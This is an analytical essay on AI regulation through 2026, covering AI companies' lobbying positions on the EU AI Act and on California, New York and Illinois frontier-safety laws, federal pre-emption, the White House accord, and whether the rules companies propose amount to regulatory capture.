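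Broockman and colleagues concluded that a general belief in markets explains part of the founders' hostility to regulation, in addition to their financial interests. To test whether self-interest alone explained it, they asked some respondents whether it was fair for Uber to raise its fares when demand was high, and others whether it was fair for florists to raise their prices on a holiday. Among founders, 93% thought Uber's pricing was fair and 96% thought the florists' was, although few of them probably had a financial interest in florists. Most members of the public in both parties thought the florists' pricing was unfair. The founders were also more opposed than Democrats to regulating banks, health insurers and oil companies, by about the same margin as for drones and self-driving cars.

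The survey took place almost six years before ChatGPT and did not cover catastrophic risk, and most respondents ran companies far smaller than OpenAI. It is still a useful baseline. Founders who ask for a licensing agency disagree with most of their peers, while those who oppose a bill may be acting on a principle they would also apply to businesses outside technology, such as florists.

### OpenAI and the European AI Act

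The European AI Act imposes its heaviest duties, such as traceability and human oversight, on AI systems it classes as "high risk". In 2022 legislators were deciding whether a general-purpose model belonged in that class regardless of its use. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used freedom of information requests to find out what OpenAI had told the legislators.

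Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in June 2022, and the company followed up in September with a seven-page paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, though it accepted that customers could put the model to high-risk uses. It asked legislators to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images people might mistake for human work. It also wanted exemptions for drafting job descriptions and exam questions, and permission to update its systems for safety reasons without waiting for a new official assessment.

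The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave general-purpose systems a shorter list of duties instead of treating them as inherently high risk. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. But Google and Microsoft had wanted much the same thing, and the documents do not show whose arguments persuaded the legislators.

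OpenAI's lobbying was somewhat less hypocritical than it first appears. The company sent its paper before it released ChatGPT, and eight months before Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Altman wanted licences only for systems above a certain scale, so he could consistently believe that GPT-3 didn't need one. OpenAI's broader complaint, that the draft might class all its general-purpose systems as high risk by default, is harder to defend, because those systems would presumably have included much stronger ones later. In the same month as his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he withdrew the threat within days.

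In the summer of 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the final law. OpenAI signed it, publicly agreeing to follow the lighter rules it had won. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also signed. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the first serious American attempt to make frontier AI developers legally responsible for preventing a catastrophe. Its official sponsors, which helped bring it before the legislature, were the political arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice and the advocacy group Economic Security California Action.

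The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that no publicly known model had clearly crossed. Developers would have to write a safety plan before training such a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not release the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack costing at least $500 million. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers. The early version created a state agency to oversee these rules and let prosecutors charge people with perjury for lying about their safety plans.

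OpenAI opposed it. In a letter to Wiener in August 2024, the company argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI and that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, and that leaving would not help because the bill covered anyone doing business in the state. Google and Meta also objected. Meta's complaint was more specific than OpenAI's. It was particularly worried about liability for models that anyone can download and modify, because a developer who gives away a model has little control over how it is used.

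Anthropic said in July that it would support the bill if legislators changed it. It wanted them to drop the new agency and to penalise companies mainly after something had gone wrong, on the theory that fear of liability would make developers careful. In August legislators removed the agency and the perjury provision. They also largely prevented the attorney general from suing a company for poor safety practices until those practices had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", adding that Anthropic was not certain of this.

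These changes made the bill much less precautionary. The first version would have let the state act against a careless developer before anyone was hurt, but after the amendments it would usually have had to wait. In June 2026, Amodei defended Anthropic's earlier reluctance with his familiar argument that laws written too soon may miss the real risks. That argument would justify narrow rules, but it is a weaker reason for waiting until after a disaster to enforce them. By November 2026, Amodei was asking for the government to have the power to block training before any harm occurred.

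Musk supported the bill in August 2024, calling it "a tough call" but saying that California should probably pass it. The bill would bind his own company, xAI, and his support was consistent with what he had told the governors in 2017. Hendrycks was advising xAI at the time, so Musk's endorsement was not completely independent of the bill's sponsors. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also supported the bill, some of them contradicting their employers.

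Hendrycks was also accused of a conflict of interest. He had co-founded Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, and critics pointed out that a bill requiring safety audits might bring it customers. In July 2024 he announced that he was giving up his shares and would advise the company without pay, and he invited the venture capitalists opposing the bill to do the same with their AI investments. The conflict was real, and he should have dealt with it before the bill was halfway through the legislature. But he did give up his financial stake, which suggests that money was not why he supported the bill.

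Both houses passed SB 1047 by large margins, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when a smaller specialised one might be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. He thought it could give the public a false sense of security. Newsom was right that size is a crude measure of danger, but covering small models too would have made the bill much more burdensome, and the companies had already complained that it was too burdensome.

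### Three state laws that passed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended starting with transparency. Wiener followed much of that advice in SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and which took effect in January 2026. Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model on release, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. It does not forbid the release of a dangerous model, and legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before passing it.

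Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, saying that it would have preferred a federal law but that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for one. OpenAI wrote to Newsom before the vote asking California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European code or had a safety agreement with the federal government. That rule could have left OpenAI with few new duties in California. The news site TechCrunch reported that OpenAI and Meta lobbied against the bill. Both companies spoke well of it after it became law.

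New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had not taken a position, but complained that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies with large fines for minor infractions. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the state assembly, answered that it did not apply to small companies.

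Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025 after getting legislators to agree to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The final version drops the ban on release and cuts the fines to $1 million and $3 million, but it requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it. Amodei now lists RAISE among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass. That is fair for the final version, but he does not mention that one of his co-founders criticised the stricter one.

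In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as closely following California's and New York's definitions but adding a mandatory independent audit. Outside auditors must check the largest developers every year. California's SB 1047, which failed two years earlier, had also included audits. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The law also stops cities and counties from writing their own AI rules, and its fines are the same as New York's.

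The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, an Illinois AI safety bill, as it went through the legislature. The House passed it unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. Anthropic's head of state relations said in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* that the company was proud to be the first AI laboratory to back the bill.

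OpenAI's support for SB 315 is good evidence that it no longer objects to state laws as such. But that spring it had also backed another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from liability for mass deaths or enormous financial losses if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed SB 3444, which divided the two companies more clearly than any other state bill.

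The law firm Crowell & Moring concluded in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) that the three state laws amount to a national framework in practice. This is reasonable, because no frontier company is likely to run one safety programme for Illinois and another for the rest of the country. But even together, the three laws do not let any government stop a company from training or releasing a model.

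### Altman returns to the Senate

In May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies could release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership. Two years earlier, he had asked another Senate panel for a licensing agency. He now preferred a single light federal framework and said it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of state rules.

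That was nearly the opposite of his 2023 position, since a licence that an agency can refuse is a form of prior approval. Altman's defenders can point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a surprisingly strong model that January, and that the American lead looked smaller than it had in 2023. But the danger he had described to senators in 2023 had not gone away, and models had become much more capable. His earlier objection to SB 1047 also looks weaker. OpenAI had said that frontier AI was a matter for Congress, but when Congress asked, Altman argued against the kind of rule he had once suggested.

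### The fight over state laws

A single national standard could be stricter or weaker than the state laws it replaces. The debate in Washington has been about pre-emption, the power of Congress to override state law. Most of the early proposals would have overridden state laws without putting much in their place.

Later in May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep the ban. In March, OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state AI rules, offering voluntary cooperation with the federal government in return. Amodei opposed the ban in the *New York Times*, calling a ten-year moratorium far too blunt when AI might change the world within two years, and proposed a federal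 transparency standard instead. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Amodei's article may have helped, but he can't take much of the credit, because state governors, child-safety groups and many Republicans had also opposed the ban.

Trump took a different approach in December 2025, ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the 269-page draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group complained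 that it did too little to address the dangers of advanced AI.

Senate negotiators offered the states a better deal in September. In exchange for overriding state AI laws, their draft would give AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to avoid foreseeable harm) and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had requested a similar blocking power in June. The draft would not give him everything he wants, because his November outline lets states go further than the federal minimum.

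Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' midterm victory, though a federal standard has become more likely.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary agreement called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The six leaders were Amodei, Musk, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. Microsoft and Amazon were not among the six companies.

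The companies promised to set up strong internal controls on their models, have an independent auditor check whether the controls work, and have a board committee at each company review the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. According to the accord, it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Trump called the accord "morally binding". In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball found no enforcement mechanism and wrote that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

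Amodei said afterwards that AI had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion. Huang said there was no conflict between innovation and safety. He had rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown two weeks earlier, so an agreement both men could sign was unlikely to slow AI development. Critics wanted more. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the harm.

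AI companies had made voluntary pledges before the accord. Seven leading companies, including four of the accord's six signatories, made safety commitments to President Biden in July 2023, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second group that September. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration and the main AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework in August 2026, and that smaller laboratories were annoyed because the government kept the framework's rules private.

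The accord has since gained deadlines. The companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same day.

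These deadlines are modest. The auditors are due a month before the standards they will presumably be checking, which the companies will write themselves. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The Illinois law, by contrast, requires an audit every year and lets the attorney general seek fines, although its audits don't begin until 2028. If the companies keep their word, the accord will put auditors inside them at least a year before any law does.

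The companies may have had little chance of getting more than a voluntary agreement from Trump, who said on the day they signed that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. The agreement was better than nothing, and Amodei still asked Congress for binding rules two months later. But the White House could also cite the agreement when other people asked for a law.

### Who backed what

In the table, "silent" means that the main coverage of a bill reports no public position from the company itself. Trade associations lobbied on several of these bills, and a company can leave the lobbying to its association. "Supported" in the last column means support for overriding state laws.

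| Company | EU AI Act, 2022–23 | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | Federal bar on state laws, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Altman) | Sought changes | Opposed | Sought changes | Supported the final version | Supported | Supported the general idea |
| Anthropic (Amodei) | Silent | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | Supported | Sought changes, then supported | Supported | Opposed |
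| xAI (Musk) | Silent | Supported | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Google (Hassabis at DeepMind) | Sought changes | Opposed | Silent | Silent | Silent | Supported |
| Meta (Zuckerberg) | Sought changes | Opposed | Opposed | Silent | Silent | Supported |

Anthropic has the best record of matching its words with its conduct, although it helped to weaken SB 1047 and criticised RAISE before supporting it. OpenAI's record has improved. It resisted nearly every binding measure in 2024 and 2025, but in 2026 it backed the strictest state law so far. Musk supported the most demanding bill and then seems to have lost interest. At the end of 2025 xAI sued California over a separate law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. One might have expected Musk to do more for the bills that followed, since he had told the governors in 2017 that AI threatened civilisation.

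It is risky to judge a founder by a company's lobbying. Hassabis signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and the next year Google opposed SB 1047. He ran the company's AI laboratory, but he did not own Google or direct its government relations. Altman and Amodei run their companies, so they can't disclaim their companies' lobbying on those grounds.

The companies were also more willing to support a bill after legislators removed its strongest parts. The original versions of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act would both have prohibited some releases, and neither became law in that form. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish information, and several already published something similar. But OpenAI and Anthropic have also supported stricter requirements. Both backed SB 315, which includes yearly outside audits that California's legislators had considered too much the year before.

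A person can plainly want regulation and still oppose a bad bill, which is the standard reply to the charge of hypocrisy. Some academics with no AI company to protect opposed SB 1047, including university research allies of the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li who feared it would harm open models. Newsom also reasonably objected to using a model's size to measure its danger. The survey of founders suggests that some would dislike a regulation even if it didn't affect their own business.

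But the reply is convincing only if the company says what a good bill would contain and then supports one. Anthropic did that in 2024, when it listed its objections, got many of them accepted and moved to lukewarm support. OpenAI's case for a federal law would have been more persuasive if Altman had asked the Senate for a demanding one in 2025. The claim that OpenAI opposes every real law was fair in 2024 but is now out of date.

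Neither company has yet faced a vote on a bill that would let the government stop it from training or releasing a model, which would be the hardest test. Amodei has asked in writing for the government to have that power. Altman proposed a version of it in 2023, called it disastrous in 2025, and in 2026 proposed limits on superintelligence without giving any government the power to enforce them.

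## Would the rules they want shut out competitors?

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei's outline for a law appeared, David Sacks called it regulatory capture. He wrote that complying would involve "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but start-ups could not (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). If Sacks is right, a law meant to restrain the most powerful AI companies would protect them from competition, and their customers would pay more.

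### How an industry can profit from regulation

The economist George Stigler gave the theory of regulatory capture its standard form in 1971. He argued that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit", and not to protect the public, as most people assumed. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites this line as the seminal statement of the idea. One of the best things a government can give an established company is a barrier against newcomers. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a new major airline start in the United States since 1938.

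Regulatory capture depends on who has a reason to lobby. If a rule costs 300 million customers $1 a year each and brings ten companies $30 million each, no customer will travel to Washington over a dollar, but each company can afford lobbyists. Dickinson expects the same to happen with AI, and would rather rely on old, general law, such as fraud and negligence law, than on new rules that Google and Facebook will help draft. But industries don't always get their way. Congress opened trucking to competition in 1980 even though the established companies and their union fought it.

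In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked on regulation in Washington, explained how such rules find popular support. Some American states banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the bans closed their legal competitors one day a week. A politician could please both groups while talking only about morality. Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" don't have to meet or like each other for this to work.

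R Street, an American think tank that favours private governance over government regulation, applies the bootleggers-and-Baptists model to AI safety. It casts safety advocates as the Baptists and accepts that many are "undoubtedly sincere". It casts the leading AI companies as the bootleggers, with fierce competition as their motive. R Street says the technical lead has passed back and forth among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and the price of a model of a given quality has fallen by about 80% since 2023. A company losing the power to set prices might well welcome a rule that burdens its rivals more than itself.

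Such a rule is easier to get for AI because frightened voters welcome restrictions and officials have to ask the companies how the technology works. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf similarly argued in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that AI safety rules are vulnerable to organisations with an economic or ideological interest in their content.

### Who makes the accusation

Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's model to the argument about AI in June 2023, a few weeks after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the Baptists were people who truly believed that AI might destroy humanity. The bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money as a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from start-ups and from open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. He suspected that many people paid to warn about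 AI were bootleggers too. His precedent was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to restrain the biggest American banks, and after which those banks grew bigger. This precedent is weaker than it sounds, because the big banks had also taken over several failing rivals during the financial crisis, before the law existed.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, so they were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He said this gave lobbyists a weapon. The same month, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture and warned that, if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI.

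In October 2025, when he was still the White House's AI adviser, Sacks wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. He was still making the accusation in August 2026, when Fortune (2026) explained it as a claim that Anthropic uses fear to get rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) compares this to letting brand-name drug makers design the approval process for generics. Eric Miller, the adviser who wrote it, thinks that only rich companies could afford the independent testing Amodei wants, and that a ten-person start-up could not cope with the paperwork.

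The accusers have interests of their own. Ng, Andreessen and Sacks all invest in start-ups, and in 2023 Meta was giving its models away, so restrictions on open models would have hurt it directly. Wei, Ezell and colleagues question the sincerity of companies and investors whose accusations of capture seem self-serving, citing Andreessen and LeCun among their examples in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* But these interests don't refute the accusation, just as Anthropic's interests don't refute its warnings.

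Anthropic's side answered in August 2026, in a post archived by the newsletter The Code. The writer says the company tries very hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give small ones an advantage. The writer also disputes that regulation always concentrates power, arguing that courts can feel stuffy and elitist but protect weak people far better than mob justice does. The general point is reasonable, but whether it applies to a particular AI law depends on what the law costs and who has to pay.

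### What a fixed cost does to a small company

A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. Suppose a law makes every AI developer hire auditors, write risk assessments and employ people to deal with the regulator, at a total cost of $10 million a year for each company. (All the numbers here are illustrative.) A large company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.05% of it on compliance. A start-up with revenue of $20 million spends half, and probably closes. If the start-up would otherwise have taken $100 million a year in sales from the large company, and those sales earn the large company 20 cents of profit on the dollar, the law costs it $10 million a year but preserves $20 million in profit, leaving it better off.

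If the law exempts every company with revenue below $500 million, the start-up pays nothing and the large company still pays $10 million. The law then puts the large company at a small disadvantage.

The table adds two companies and a rule that charges $2 million per model instead of $10 million per company.

| Company | Yearly revenue | Models | $10 million per company | The same, with small firms exempt | $2 million per model, no exemption |
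|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | $20 billion | 3 | 0.05% of revenue | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Mid-sized challenger | $600 million | 2 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Maker of custom models | $100 million | 200 | 10% | Nothing | 400% |
| Start-up | $20 million | 1 | 50% | Nothing | 10% |

Sacks's objection in November was mainly about companies like the one in the third row. He wrote that big laboratories can absorb the costs, especially when they sell a single family of models, but that the rules would not work at all for the "long tail" of small models that businesses adapt for their own use. The last column supports him. A cost per model would destroy a company that makes 200 models and barely affect the giant, but a cost per company with an exemption would not have that effect.

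His objection is therefore right about one sort of rule, but the states have not passed that sort. Lawfare notes that Amodei points to SB 53 and the RAISE Act as laws that spare small laboratories, since they apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups still dispute how much this protects them, and they may be right. A hospital that buys software from an exempt start-up can still demand the kind of audit that big companies have, and start-ups that build on a big company's model may pay some of its compliance costs through higher prices.

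An exemption for small companies also leaves the next-largest challengers subject to the rules, and they threaten the largest companies more than any start-up does. Outgrowing the exemption is expensive too. A company with revenue of $490 million that keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar would need another $50 million in sales just to pay for compliance. That would be annoying, but it probably wouldn't stop a fast-growing company.

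### Where to draw the line

The argument about fixed costs turned to a specific threshold in October 2026, when *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted and was circulating in Congress. The draft treats a model as frontier AI if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Sacks objected that this would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He also wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". So although he calls the whole project regulatory capture, a better definition would remove part of his objection.

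Sacks has a good case that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in Anthropic's draft is too low. By late November the leading models used about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Outside researchers have estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵, twice the threshold, to train GPT-4, which is nearly four years old. California's threshold is ten times higher than the draft's and comes with a revenue test.

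A fixed threshold also covers more companies every year. If 10²⁵ operations cost $16 million today and the price halves every two years, they will cost $4 million in four years and $1 million in eight, which even a modest start-up could afford. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, made this objection in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), before Anthropic wrote its draft. He thinks laws should regulate frontier companies instead of individual models. Such a law could cover everything a leading laboratory does, including work on models it never sells, and exempt a small company however much computing it can afford.

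Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July 2026 with Republican and Democratic co-sponsors, and the bill sets different duties for developers of different sizes, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. Amodei promised in his November outline that the rules he proposed would cover only companies at or near the frontier. But a start-up would find a definition in a statute more useful than that promise, and the definition Anthropic had circulated six weeks earlier was much broader.

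Sacks would prefer not to have an approval regime. In September he said that product liability should discipline AI companies, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Under product liability, a company pays when its product hurts somebody. This mostly avoids the problem of fixed costs, because a start-up that harms nobody pays little beyond its insurance. Liability is much less useful against a catastrophe. Nobody would be left to collect compensation after human extinction. Even for smaller disasters, a start-up worth $20 million can't pay for a billion dollars of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful.

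### Small models that anyone can download

Exempting small companies is less simple if their models can cause harm. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. Ball explains that anyone with a model's weights can often remove its safeguards with very little computing power.

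This makes open models a much harder case than custom software for a hospital. Imagine two equally capable models, each able to help somebody make a biological weapon. The first runs only on its developer's computers, where the developer can block dangerous requests and ban the people who make them. Anyone can download the second. A rule against releasing models without reliable safeguards would set the same requirement for both, but in practice only the first could meet it. Companies that sell access to closed models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, would gain a great deal from such a rule. So LeCun's fear is reasonable even if nobody writes the rule to target open models.

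But the two models are not equally dangerous, and a rule that treats them differently may simply reflect that. Which explanation is right depends on how dangerous the open model is compared with what people can already find elsewhere, not on whether Anthropic would gain. In 2025 Ball thought the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risk, but that this might change.

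A law could limit the damage to competition by putting the duty to test on whoever first trains a powerful model, and not on the thousands of companies that later adapt it. That would answer most of Sacks's complaint about the long tail. It would not help the developer of a powerful open model that failed the test, and a legislature that wants to block dangerous releases has to accept that.

### What researchers have found

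The founders' critics mostly describe regulatory capture as a dominant company asking for strict rules. AI policy researchers worry more about having rules that are too weak, or none at all.

Wei and colleagues count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from the industry's influence over policymakers, so lobbying that leads to a good law does not qualify. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

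Most interviewees feared that the industry would bring about weak regulation or none, or rules that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. The use of regulation against competitors came up in only three of the 17 interviews, and two of those three interviewees doubted that it was happening. One said that AI companies had not yet worked out how to make money from their products, so they had no reason to protect them. That was debatable in 2024 and is plainly out of date now. The other, an economist, said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model costs a billion dollars. This argument holds up better, since a compliance bill of $10 million would add only 1% to the cost. But it applies to rivals who want to train frontier models, and Sacks is mostly talking about companies that don't.

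When the researchers asked how the industry exerts influence, experts named agenda-setting in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Agenda-setting means shaping what officials think the problem is and which solutions they consider. A company can do this by publishing its own safety policy, which legislators then use as a model. One former congressional staffer thought large companies might want their existing practices to become law, because it would cost them little and force their competitors to catch up.

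That suggestion is more plausible than the cruder versions of the charge, and it fits SB 53, which largely turned existing practice into law. Such a law can be weak and still give the leading companies a slight advantage, although SB 53 spares the small firms that would have suffered most.

The study has limits. Seventeen interviews can show what well-informed people worry about, but not how much influence anybody has. Most interviewees did not believe that American AI policy had been captured at that point. Between them, they named 14 goals for AI regulation, which makes it hard to establish that a policy goes against "the public interest".

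In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked at news coverage instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, private meetings, officials who take jobs in the industry, and retaliation against whistleblowers, and marked each one they found in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of these came from a collection of articles about capture that experts had compiled. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and of the final negotiations over the European AI Act.

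They found 249 instances, 79 in the 25 hand-picked articles and 170 in the Reuters reports. That is about 3.2 per article in the first group and 2.3 in the second. Only 11 of the 100 articles had none. The most common argument from companies and governments, in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation, and 15 articles included complaints about red tape. If the industry wanted strict rules to protect it from competitors, it would presumably complain about them less.

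There are reasons to be cautious about the figure of 249, though. Two people read each article separately, and at first they agreed exactly on only 21 of the 100, had at least one mechanism in common on another 44, and had none in common on 35. They settled the differences by discussion. The list of mechanisms is also very broad. It includes hyping a technology and breaking existing laws, which may be wrong but would not be capture in Stigler's sense. Few of the 27 mechanisms would cover a company lobbying for strict rules to hurt its rivals, and the closest is using a dominant position to set standards. The study was therefore likely to find less of this kind of capture than of the other. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

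Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can use safety work to resist oversight. A company that publishes its own tests and training methods can steer regulators away from binding law and towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. The White House accord of September 2026 looks a lot like this, since the companies agreed to write the standards for their own controls. This doesn't show that the safety work is worthless, or that the companies do it to resist oversight.

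### One bill, accused of both kinds of capture

People who thought Anthropic's draft bill was too weak attacked it as fiercely as Sacks did. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

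Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and read like "Anthropic's business interests winning out". He complained that outside evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence and no standards to meet. The laboratories could also pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, expected the evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 1047, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic told legislators that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that part.

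Sacks and Bullock can't both be entirely right about the audits. If evaluators compete to offer the cheapest and least thorough check, compliance will cost less, and the audits will do less to keep start-ups out of the market. But different clauses of one bill can serve different interests, and a law could easily cover too many companies while demanding too little of the most dangerous ones. It is better to judge each clause separately, by asking who would gain from it and who wanted it.

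| Clause | Who proposed or backed it | Who would gain | Kind of capture it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier line at 10²⁵ operations | Anthropic, in its draft | Big laboratories, if the line catches small rivals | Through strict rules |
| Revenue test of $500 million in SB 53 | Anthropic, by endorsing the law | Small companies | Neither |
| Blocking a model only through a federal court | Anthropic, in its draft | Frontier laboratories | Through weak rules |
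| Evaluators who certify themselves | Anthropic, in its draft | Any company that needs an audit | Through weak rules |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Amodei, in November | Companies behind the leaders | Neither |

The waiting period is the hardest item to reconcile with the view that Anthropic only wants to hold back its rivals, because it would slow the companies with the best models, including Anthropic. The 10²⁵ threshold is the hardest for Anthropic to defend. Anthropic might have chosen it carelessly, or out of caution because the European AI Act uses the same number, but a company that claims to protect small firms should have noticed the problem.

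Outsiders usually can't tell who asked for a clause. American companies have to report how much they spend on lobbying and which bills they lobby on, but not what they want the bills to contain. The public learned about Anthropic's draft because somebody leaked it. If companies had to publish the text they give to legislators, it would be much easier to tell a rule shaped to serve those companies from one that is merely clumsy. Researchers could also check whether fewer new companies enter the market after a law takes effect, though the state laws are still too new for that.

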